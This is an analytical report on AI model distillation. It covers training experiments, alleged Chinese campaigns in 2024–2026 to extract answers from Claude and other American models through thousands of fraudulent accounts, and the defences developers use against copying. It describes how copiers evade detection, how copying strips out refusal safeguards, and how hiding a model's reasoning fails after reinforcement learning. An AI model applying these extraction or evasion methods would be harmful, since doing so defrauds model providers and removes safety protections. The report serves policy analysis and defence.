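An experiment with only 1,000 examples shows that the number of examples is not the main explanation. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a Google Gemini reasoning model about 59,000 questions and recorded its reasoning. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those that needed longer reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 graphics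 processors.

The student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. It solved 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop too soon, to keep it working. Its teacher solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, but training on 1,000 examples chosen at random worked much worse, so a rival would still have to collect far more answers than it used.

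Only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the chosen set were correct, according to an automatic grader. Almost half of the answers would have misled the student, so it must have learned mainly from how Gemini worked through the problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the Qwen model's weights. Gudibande and colleagues had much weaker models to train in 2023, so better starting models probably also explain part of the improvement.

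*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's for a later version. The DeepSeek student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored well above the original s1 on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

### Where distillation enters the training recipe

A developer that copies a competitor still has to carry out most of the training itself. A current reasoning model typically goes through these stages:

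1. Pre-training. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model from which it built R1. That is about 3,700 times as much text as R1's students learned from. Some web pages contain other models' answers, so a little distillation can happen here by accident.
2. Supervised training. The model learns to reproduce worked answers to chosen questions. The answers may come from people, from the developer's own models or from a competitor's. This is where a rival can make most use of a closed model.
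3. Reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems and earns a reward for each answer that a program finds correct. It has to generate these attempts itself.
4. Merging. Some developers train a separate expert in each subject by reinforcement learning, then distil the experts into a single model.

The stages also differ in cost. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites $5.576 million for training V3, excluding earlier research and experiments, and about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. He notes that DeepSeek supplied most of its cost figures itself and that later analyses have questioned them. If the figures are roughly right, a rival that copied only R1's answers would have avoided the cheaper stage.

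#### Why a teacher helps reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning shows how a teacher's answers prepare a model for the third stage. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt earns a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training gives it the score

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing.

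A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If training on a teacher's answers raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%. A rival can therefore use a modest number of copied answers to make its own reinforcement learning productive.

A large enough model can learn to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model's training data probably included other models' reasoning from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small Qwen mathematics model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model. This model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

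Smaller models seem to need a teacher more than larger ones do. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, though DeepSeek had to train R1 first. *DeepSeek-R1* describes distillation as economical and effective, but adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require better base models and more reinforcement learning.

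#### Distillation inside one company

Much of the distillation in recent technical reports involves no competitor. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a model trained on one subject after another tends to lose earlier skills. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra avoid this by merging expert models. The merging works like the Qwen3 training described earlier, with an expert in each subject grading the student's own answers. NVIDIA used more than ten experts.

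The experts are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model, so their advantage comes from specialised training. The method requires probabilities that sellers of closed models do not provide, so a rival that copies it from published reports has to train the experts itself.

### How much compute copying saves

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for such a difference and concluded that it can probably reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do as well as one with 40% of it.

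Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. It has three main parts:

- R1's students matched other models' mathematics scores with orders of magnitude less pre-training compute. On graduate-level science they needed only several times less.
- Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed to this, so Epoch AI treats the figure as an upper limit.
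- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The third comparison is the weakest. A 56% preference corresponds to a lead of only about 42 Elo points, but the raters in Gudibande and colleagues' study also liked copies that got their facts wrong. Epoch AI notes that mini models often do worse on tests of knowledge. OpenAI can also give its student models full access to the teacher model, which a rival would not have.

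The first comparison is more relevant to rivals than Epoch AI suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary supervised training of the student models on samples of R1's output, whereas Epoch AI describes them as having learned from R1's full probabilities. A rival could train a student on output samples from any model whose reasoning is visible.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why copying may save less than these cases suggest. Small students lose much of the teacher's ability, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of skills. Developers may tune students to particular tests. Leading developers can keep their best models to themselves, and developers that copy them still have to pay for their own reinforcement learning.

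A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up a larger share of its research compute. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that MiniMax's share was higher, as this predicts, but Z.ai's was not. The comparison covers too few companies to be strong evidence either way.

#### Lambert's case that copying matters less

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copying is becoming less important. When developers did little reinforcement learning, supervised training produced most of the improvement over the base model, so a teacher model's answers helped a great deal. Reinforcement learning now accounts for a much larger share of a model's final performance. He thinks using the most expensive closed models to grade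 a student model's attempts wouldn't help enough to justify the cost.

Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected model works best. An open-weight teacher may be easier to learn from because developers can modify it. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a developer that avoided closed models could still use a teacher nearly as good.

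He still sees a use for copying when a developer enters a new field. For example, American companies are far ahead on a benchmark of research-level physics. A rival could collect some physics problems, have a leading model solve them, and use the solutions to start its own training. The rival would then have much more work to do, including generating and filtering more examples and extensive reinforcement learning.

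Lambert bases his account on experience building models and does not measure how much copying contributes. His account is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because a teacher model's answers could save a rival a lot of compute early on even if they account for a shrinking share of the final result. The clearest disagreement is over the value of access to the very best model, which recent experiments have tested directly.

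### Tests on long agent tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer's command line. Agents are harder to copy than models that answer one question at a time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that recorded runs cover only the situations the teacher encountered. A student's errors also compound over a long task.

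Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on the same tasks. They turned questions from the programming website Stack Overflow into command-line tasks for an agent and kept 8,100 that all four teachers had solved. They then trained separate Qwen3 students on each teacher's record of solving them. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. Before this training, the two Qwen3 models scored 2.5% and 3.4%.

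| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best of the teacher models at the tasks, but students learned least from it. They learned most from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was the worst at the tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often each teacher inspected files before changing them. Claude finished in an average of 3.8 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 checked much more and took 7.3. A strong model that can predict what a file is likely to contain can skip that step, but a weaker student that copies the shortcut will make mistakes.

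Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers left DeepSeek-V3.2's checks in the record but did not train the student to reproduce them, and the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. In the other, they told Claude to inspect everything thoroughly before acting. Training on Claude's new records raised the larger student's score by about four points, to 19.5%, and Claude also solved more tasks.

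The second experiment weakens the claim that strong models are bad teachers. A rival that can query Claude can also tell it how to behave, and a simple instruction of this kind removed about four fifths of Claude's disadvantage. The study's design also put Claude at a disadvantage, because the researchers used only tasks that every teacher could solve, and a stronger teacher's main advantage may be on tasks that the others fail. Even the students of DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from Claude, because it had written the tasks. According to Lambert, good tasks are often the hardest part of supervised training to obtain.

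Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, ran more than 100 experiments on how to choose training data for agents. They too found that the model with the best scores is not necessarily the best teacher. One possible reason, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that a strong teacher's records can be too long or complex for a small student to absorb. With the same teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student scored anywhere from 0% to 32% on a test of fixing software bugs, depending on which of 95 task sources its 10,000 training examples came from. Companies reveal little about such choices. Raoof and colleagues note that DeepSeek's paper on V4 has more than 50 pages but only two paragraphs on training data.

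Raoof and colleagues' results also show that copying still works well for developers without large budgets. Training on 100,000 records raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Two other models, trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 examples, averaged only about 27%. This counts against Lambert's view at small scale, but commercial developers do far more reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues also found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on the copied records and then by reinforcement learning worked better than training it on the records alone.

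Students remain further behind their teachers on these tasks than in mathematics. Training on about 15,000 records from DeepSeek-V3.2 raised Yang and colleagues' larger student to 24.3%, just over 60% of its teacher's score. R1's student of the same size reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is rough. More records of the same kind may not help much, since a competing model trained on about 490,000 scored only 27.4%.

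Correcting the student during its own attempts looks more promising. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents this as the remedy for compounding errors. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a version in which the teacher steps in where a student's error would affect later decisions. This method beat the best competing one by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The gains were largest on tasks where later steps depended most on earlier ones. The teacher was an open-weight Qwen3 model, so the researchers could run it themselves and consult it at any point in the student's attempt.

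## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

American AI companies say that Chinese developers have done on a commercial scale what researchers did in these experiments. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have between them accused at least seven Chinese companies of training on American models' answers without permission. There is good evidence that several of these companies collected millions of answers, but much less evidence of how far their models depend on them. The US government's boldest claim about that dependence goes well beyond the evidence.

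### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

A company that sells access to a model can see what its customers ask, how they pay and where they connect from, but not what they do with the answers. Its reports are therefore better evidence that a rival queried the model than that the rival trained on the answers.

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large-scale distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

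Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of around 670 each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
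| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic attributed the accounts by matching network addresses and details of the requests, and in some cases by comparing its findings with those of other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

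The MiniMax case comes closest to showing what Claude's answers were meant for. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they don't usually send tens of thousands of variations on one request from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

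Outsiders can't check these attributions because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The company also competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports limits on chip sales to China, a policy its report defends.

The three campaigns differ greatly in size. According to Lambert, developers' supervised training sets have held around a million prompts. MiniMax's exchanges could fill several such sets even after heavy filtering, while DeepSeek's could not fill one. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have had much effect, and that DeepSeek was probably starting off an internal model or running a small experiment. But a small set of well-chosen examples can help, as the 1,000 used to train s1 did.

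In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the two leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Alibaba is much larger than the companies Anthropic had accused before, and the number of exchanges was about 1.7 times the total for the three earlier campaigns.

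On 10 September Anthropic published a longer report on seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises coverage by The Hacker News, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. In a new charge, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, among others, of misusing their users' data, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Some laboratories had allegedly fed their users' conversations into Claude, or passed customers' requests to it without telling them.

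Real requests would be useful to these companies because good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. But people who thought they were talking to a Chinese model would not have known that their words were going to an American company.

A commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid"), objects that Anthropic used the label "distillation attack" for three different charges: breaking a contract, opening fake accounts, and passing on users' requests. The distinction is useful because only the first charge depends on what the companies did with Claude's answers. Opening fake accounts and secretly passing on private conversations would be wrong even if nobody trained a model on the results.

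### The American government's advisory

By April 2026, the US government was making the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models' abilities. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

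On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies used intermediaries to get around American restrictions, and the Chinese government probably knew.

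The agencies could combine records from several American companies with their own intelligence, so they may know more than any one company. But the advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without giving evidence.

Some of what it lists is not obviously wrongdoing. Moonshot's entry includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released under a licence allowing anyone to use and modify it. MiniMax's entry includes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write MiniMax's own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it is different from training on a model's answers.

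### The disputed training data for R1, V3 and Kimi K3

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those American models existed. But it kept the names for later versions, which could have been trained on outputs from most of the listed models, as the table shows.

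| American model | Released | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
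| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The later models on the list don't fit the advisory's own dates. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, when the distillation supposedly ended. The agencies may have included models from a longer campaign. They were also careless with names, since the "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" on the list are presumably GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025.

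A more serious problem is that the table supports the charge against DeepSeek's later models much better than the charge against the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to train R1, and neither is a reasoning model. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers to improve R1's writing or general knowledge, but R1 could hardly have learned its long chains of reasoning from them. The table may be incomplete, and DeepSeek may have had another source.

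The advisory also claims that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and K3 was already in use by early September, so Moonshot had less than three months to collect the data and train on it. Lambert, writing before the advisory came out, thought the timing meant Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

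Lambert's argument is persuasive for most of K3's training, because a developer completes the long pre-training stage before training on worked answers. The argument is weaker for the last stages. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model in a day, and supervised training on a modest set of examples can take only hours. Moonshot could therefore have added some Fable 5 answers near the end. The advisory may call the data "significant" because there were many answers, but they would not necessarily have changed K3 much.

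Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude when asked. Lambert takes this as a sign of supervised training on Claude's outputs, in which a model learns phrases Claude often uses. This evidence is suggestive, but a model could also pick up some of these phrases from conversations posted online.

### What Chinese documents show

Chinese papers and patents provide a different kind of evidence, because their authors describe their own work. In November 2026 Reuters reported on its review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the report, gives three examples:

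- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building a set of 10,750 examples in two languages. They used it to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
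- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same.

These documents show that Chinese researchers openly train their models on American models' answers, and that this has spread from universities into industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and reuse it as often as they like.

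The examples are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, and they provide little evidence about the best Chinese models. A company that had broken a supplier's rules to train its main product would be unlikely to disclose it. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

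An earlier Reuters review, published in July, covered more than 80 papers and patents and drew on material from the Jamestown Foundation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), the review's main finding was that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained specialised models on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. These models could run on local computers, which would let the military use them without sending its questions abroad. But a research paper about a model does not show that any military unit uses it.

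Reuters reports that in official papers the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models. That fits the advisory's claim that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, but does not show that Beijing directed them.

### Whether distillation is the "core" of Chinese development

The advisory calls distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The companies evidently valued the answers, since they kept rebuilding their access after being blocked. But this doesn't establish how good their models would have been without distillation.

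The amount of copied text alone is a poor guide to how much it contributed to a model. Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, yet an even smaller set of R1's answers greatly improved the student models in DeepSeek's distillation experiment. To measure the contribution, the developer would have to train the model again without the copied answers and compare the results.

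DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, did almost as well as R1 on the AIME mathematics problems. This makes it unlikely that R1's mathematical reasoning came mainly from copied solutions. But the base model may still have learned from other models' answers that were on the web or, if the advisory is right, that DeepSeek collected deliberately.

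The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If that cost is the price of buying the answers, including it would change the total only slightly. In late 2024 OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o's output was $10 per million tokens, so 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000. The objection is stronger if the advisory means the cost of developing the American models, which a company that copies their answers does not have to pay.

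American and Chinese accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in its answer. Anthropic was more cautious than the advisory, writing in February that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

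The blog Interconnected suggests why some Chinese companies might distil more than others. Its author, who had visited most of China's leading laboratories, reports that China has few businesses like the American ones that pay experts to write and grade training data. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore turned to distillation as a shortcut, while laboratories inside big technology companies could use data from the rest of the business. The author expects losing the shortcut would set some companies back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

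Later accusations count against part of this theory. Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of the biggest campaign so far, and Xiaomi, another big company, appeared in the September report. A parent company's data may reduce a laboratory's need to distil, but if Anthropic's attributions are right, it did not stop the laboratories at these two companies from doing so.

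The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the advisory's. Distillation probably saved several Chinese companies time and computing power, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that it can cut the compute needed several-fold. Nobody has shown that their models would have been poor without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the September disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

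### China's reply

The day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to let models learn from one another, and said that calling it an attack revealed American anxiety and a double standard. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition. It also warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

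The foreign ministry was less combative. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

Distillation is a common and neutral technique, as both Anthropic and the advisory accept. Their complaint is that companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service to do it. The commerce ministry's public reply does not address that conduct. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but privately told American officials that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitment.

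The legal point has some force. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and breaching a company's terms is primarily a contract dispute. The next section covers what the law does and could do about distillation.

The ministry's charge of a double standard rests partly on its claim in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). But many Chinese models are open-weight, and their licences often allow distillation, so the comparison is weak unless the American companies also broke the rules.

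A better example is how American developers gathered their own training data. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by thousands of authors who accused it of downloading pirated books, Fortune (2026) reported. The settlement covered about 500,000 works. The Huxiu commentary complains that strong companies forbid others to learn from their outputs but call it legitimate learning when they want to train on someone else's work. That is a fair criticism of the rules American companies are asking for, but it does not show that the reports of fake accounts are false.

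Chinese commentators have also questioned Anthropic's motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calling the company's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer competitors. It also holds records that could confirm or refute its account, and an independent check of them would be more useful than further argument about motives.

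### Whether copies lose the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicit copying is dangerous as well as unfair. American companies try to prevent their models from helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic says copies are unlikely to keep those protections. The Kratsios memo claims that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

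Some safeguards cannot pass to a copy. An AI company may screen requests with separate programs, and it can ban customers who misuse its model. These protections are not part of the model's answers, so a student model trained on those answers cannot learn them.

A student model can learn to refuse requests if its training data contains refusals. In the 2023 experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, models trained on general conversations with ChatGPT picked up some of its caution. But a developer that collects solutions to programming problems will receive few refusals and will probably discard the ones it gets. Anthropic's prediction is therefore reasonable for the campaigns it describes, which concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use.

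The developer can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic itself reports that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to steer away from those subjects. A company able to do that could also train its models to refuse requests for help with a weapon. If it doesn't, the safeguard is missing as much because of the company's decision as because of distillation.

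The word "safeguards" also means different things in different documents. Axios reports that in the Kratsios memo it includes mechanisms meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A Chinese developer might well remove or replace these while keeping its model's refusals to discuss weapons.

The danger of a copy without safeguards depends on which abilities it has gained. The memo acknowledges that copies do not reproduce the full abilities of American models, which reduces the risk somewhat. The danger is greater if the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then train away any remaining refusals. This is equally true of open-weight models made without distillation.

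In its February report, Anthropic gives no test results for the models it calls copies. A useful test would compare the dangerous skills and refusals of two versions of the same model, one trained with American models' answers and one without. No one has published such a comparison, so the claim that copying removes safeguards is plausible but untested.

### The Trump–Xi meeting of November 2026

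Distillation was one of several disputes over AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The main result on AI this time was that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no agreement on distillation. Bessent argued instead that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

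The Chinese foreign ministry's summary left out chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who considered progress much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

On the day of the meeting, a new US Commerce Department rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The rule may make distillation more attractive, since companies short of computing power have the most to gain from reusing another model's answers. Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrict distillation, because extracting and using answers at scale takes advanced chips. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on how much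 computing power a developer needs to turn the answers into a competitive model.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

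## What developers and governments do to prevent copying

American developers try to protect their models by hiding part of what the models write, closing suspicious accounts and making answers less useful as training data. These measures probably make copying slower and more expensive, but they did not stop the campaigns described in the previous section. The US government has promised help and threatened sanctions, though by mid-November 2026 it had apparently sanctioned nobody for distillation.

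Every technical defence is limited by the fact that an answer useful to a customer is usually also useful as a training example. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a project and a rival may want for training a model. Leaving out steps would spoil the proof for both. A developer can avoid the problem completely only by not selling the model, a choice the next section covers.

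### Hiding the reasoning

A student model can learn much more from another model's written reasoning than from its final answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show customers the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning. This makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its conclusion.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how well hiding the full reasoning and showing only summaries and answers protects Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini from copying. They trained some small student models on material based on the summaries and answers, and others on the full hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, both groups scored about the same on mathematics problems.

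A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. If a defence cut a student's success rate on a problem from 20% to 10%, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would fall only from 97% to 81%.

The students had no more than 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for commercial models. But it still casts doubt on more encouraging studies, because according to Javaheri and colleagues, all earlier tests of such defences stopped before the student had any reinforcement learning. For example, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning so that people can still follow it but students learn less from it. This worked on students with up to 32 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have checked whether the effect lasts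 after further training.

### Spotting copiers

Anthropic runs programs that look for patterns of distillation in its traffic and has tightened identity checks on the routes that fraudulent accounts used most, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for personal subscriptions that send as many requests as a whole company would. The agencies report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

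Copiers can hide by spreading their requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

Stricter detection also catches honest customers, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 24,000 copiers and 100,000 honest customers.

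Checking related requests together should work better than judging each one alone, because a request for a proof looks the same whoever sends it. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a very important direction for future work. From what companies have published, they think such checks now find copying campaigns only in hindsight. Even a perfect check on accounts would miss a rival that buys records of conversations from genuine customers or resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive.

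Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject is cruder but can work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve the hacking skills of the rival's own model. Such refusals are reasonable in a dangerous field that few customers need, but a company that refused programming or mathematics questions would lose much of its business.

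### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Closing an account alerts the copier, who can then open another. If the responses are altered instead, the copier may not notice and may keep paying for data that does little to improve its model.

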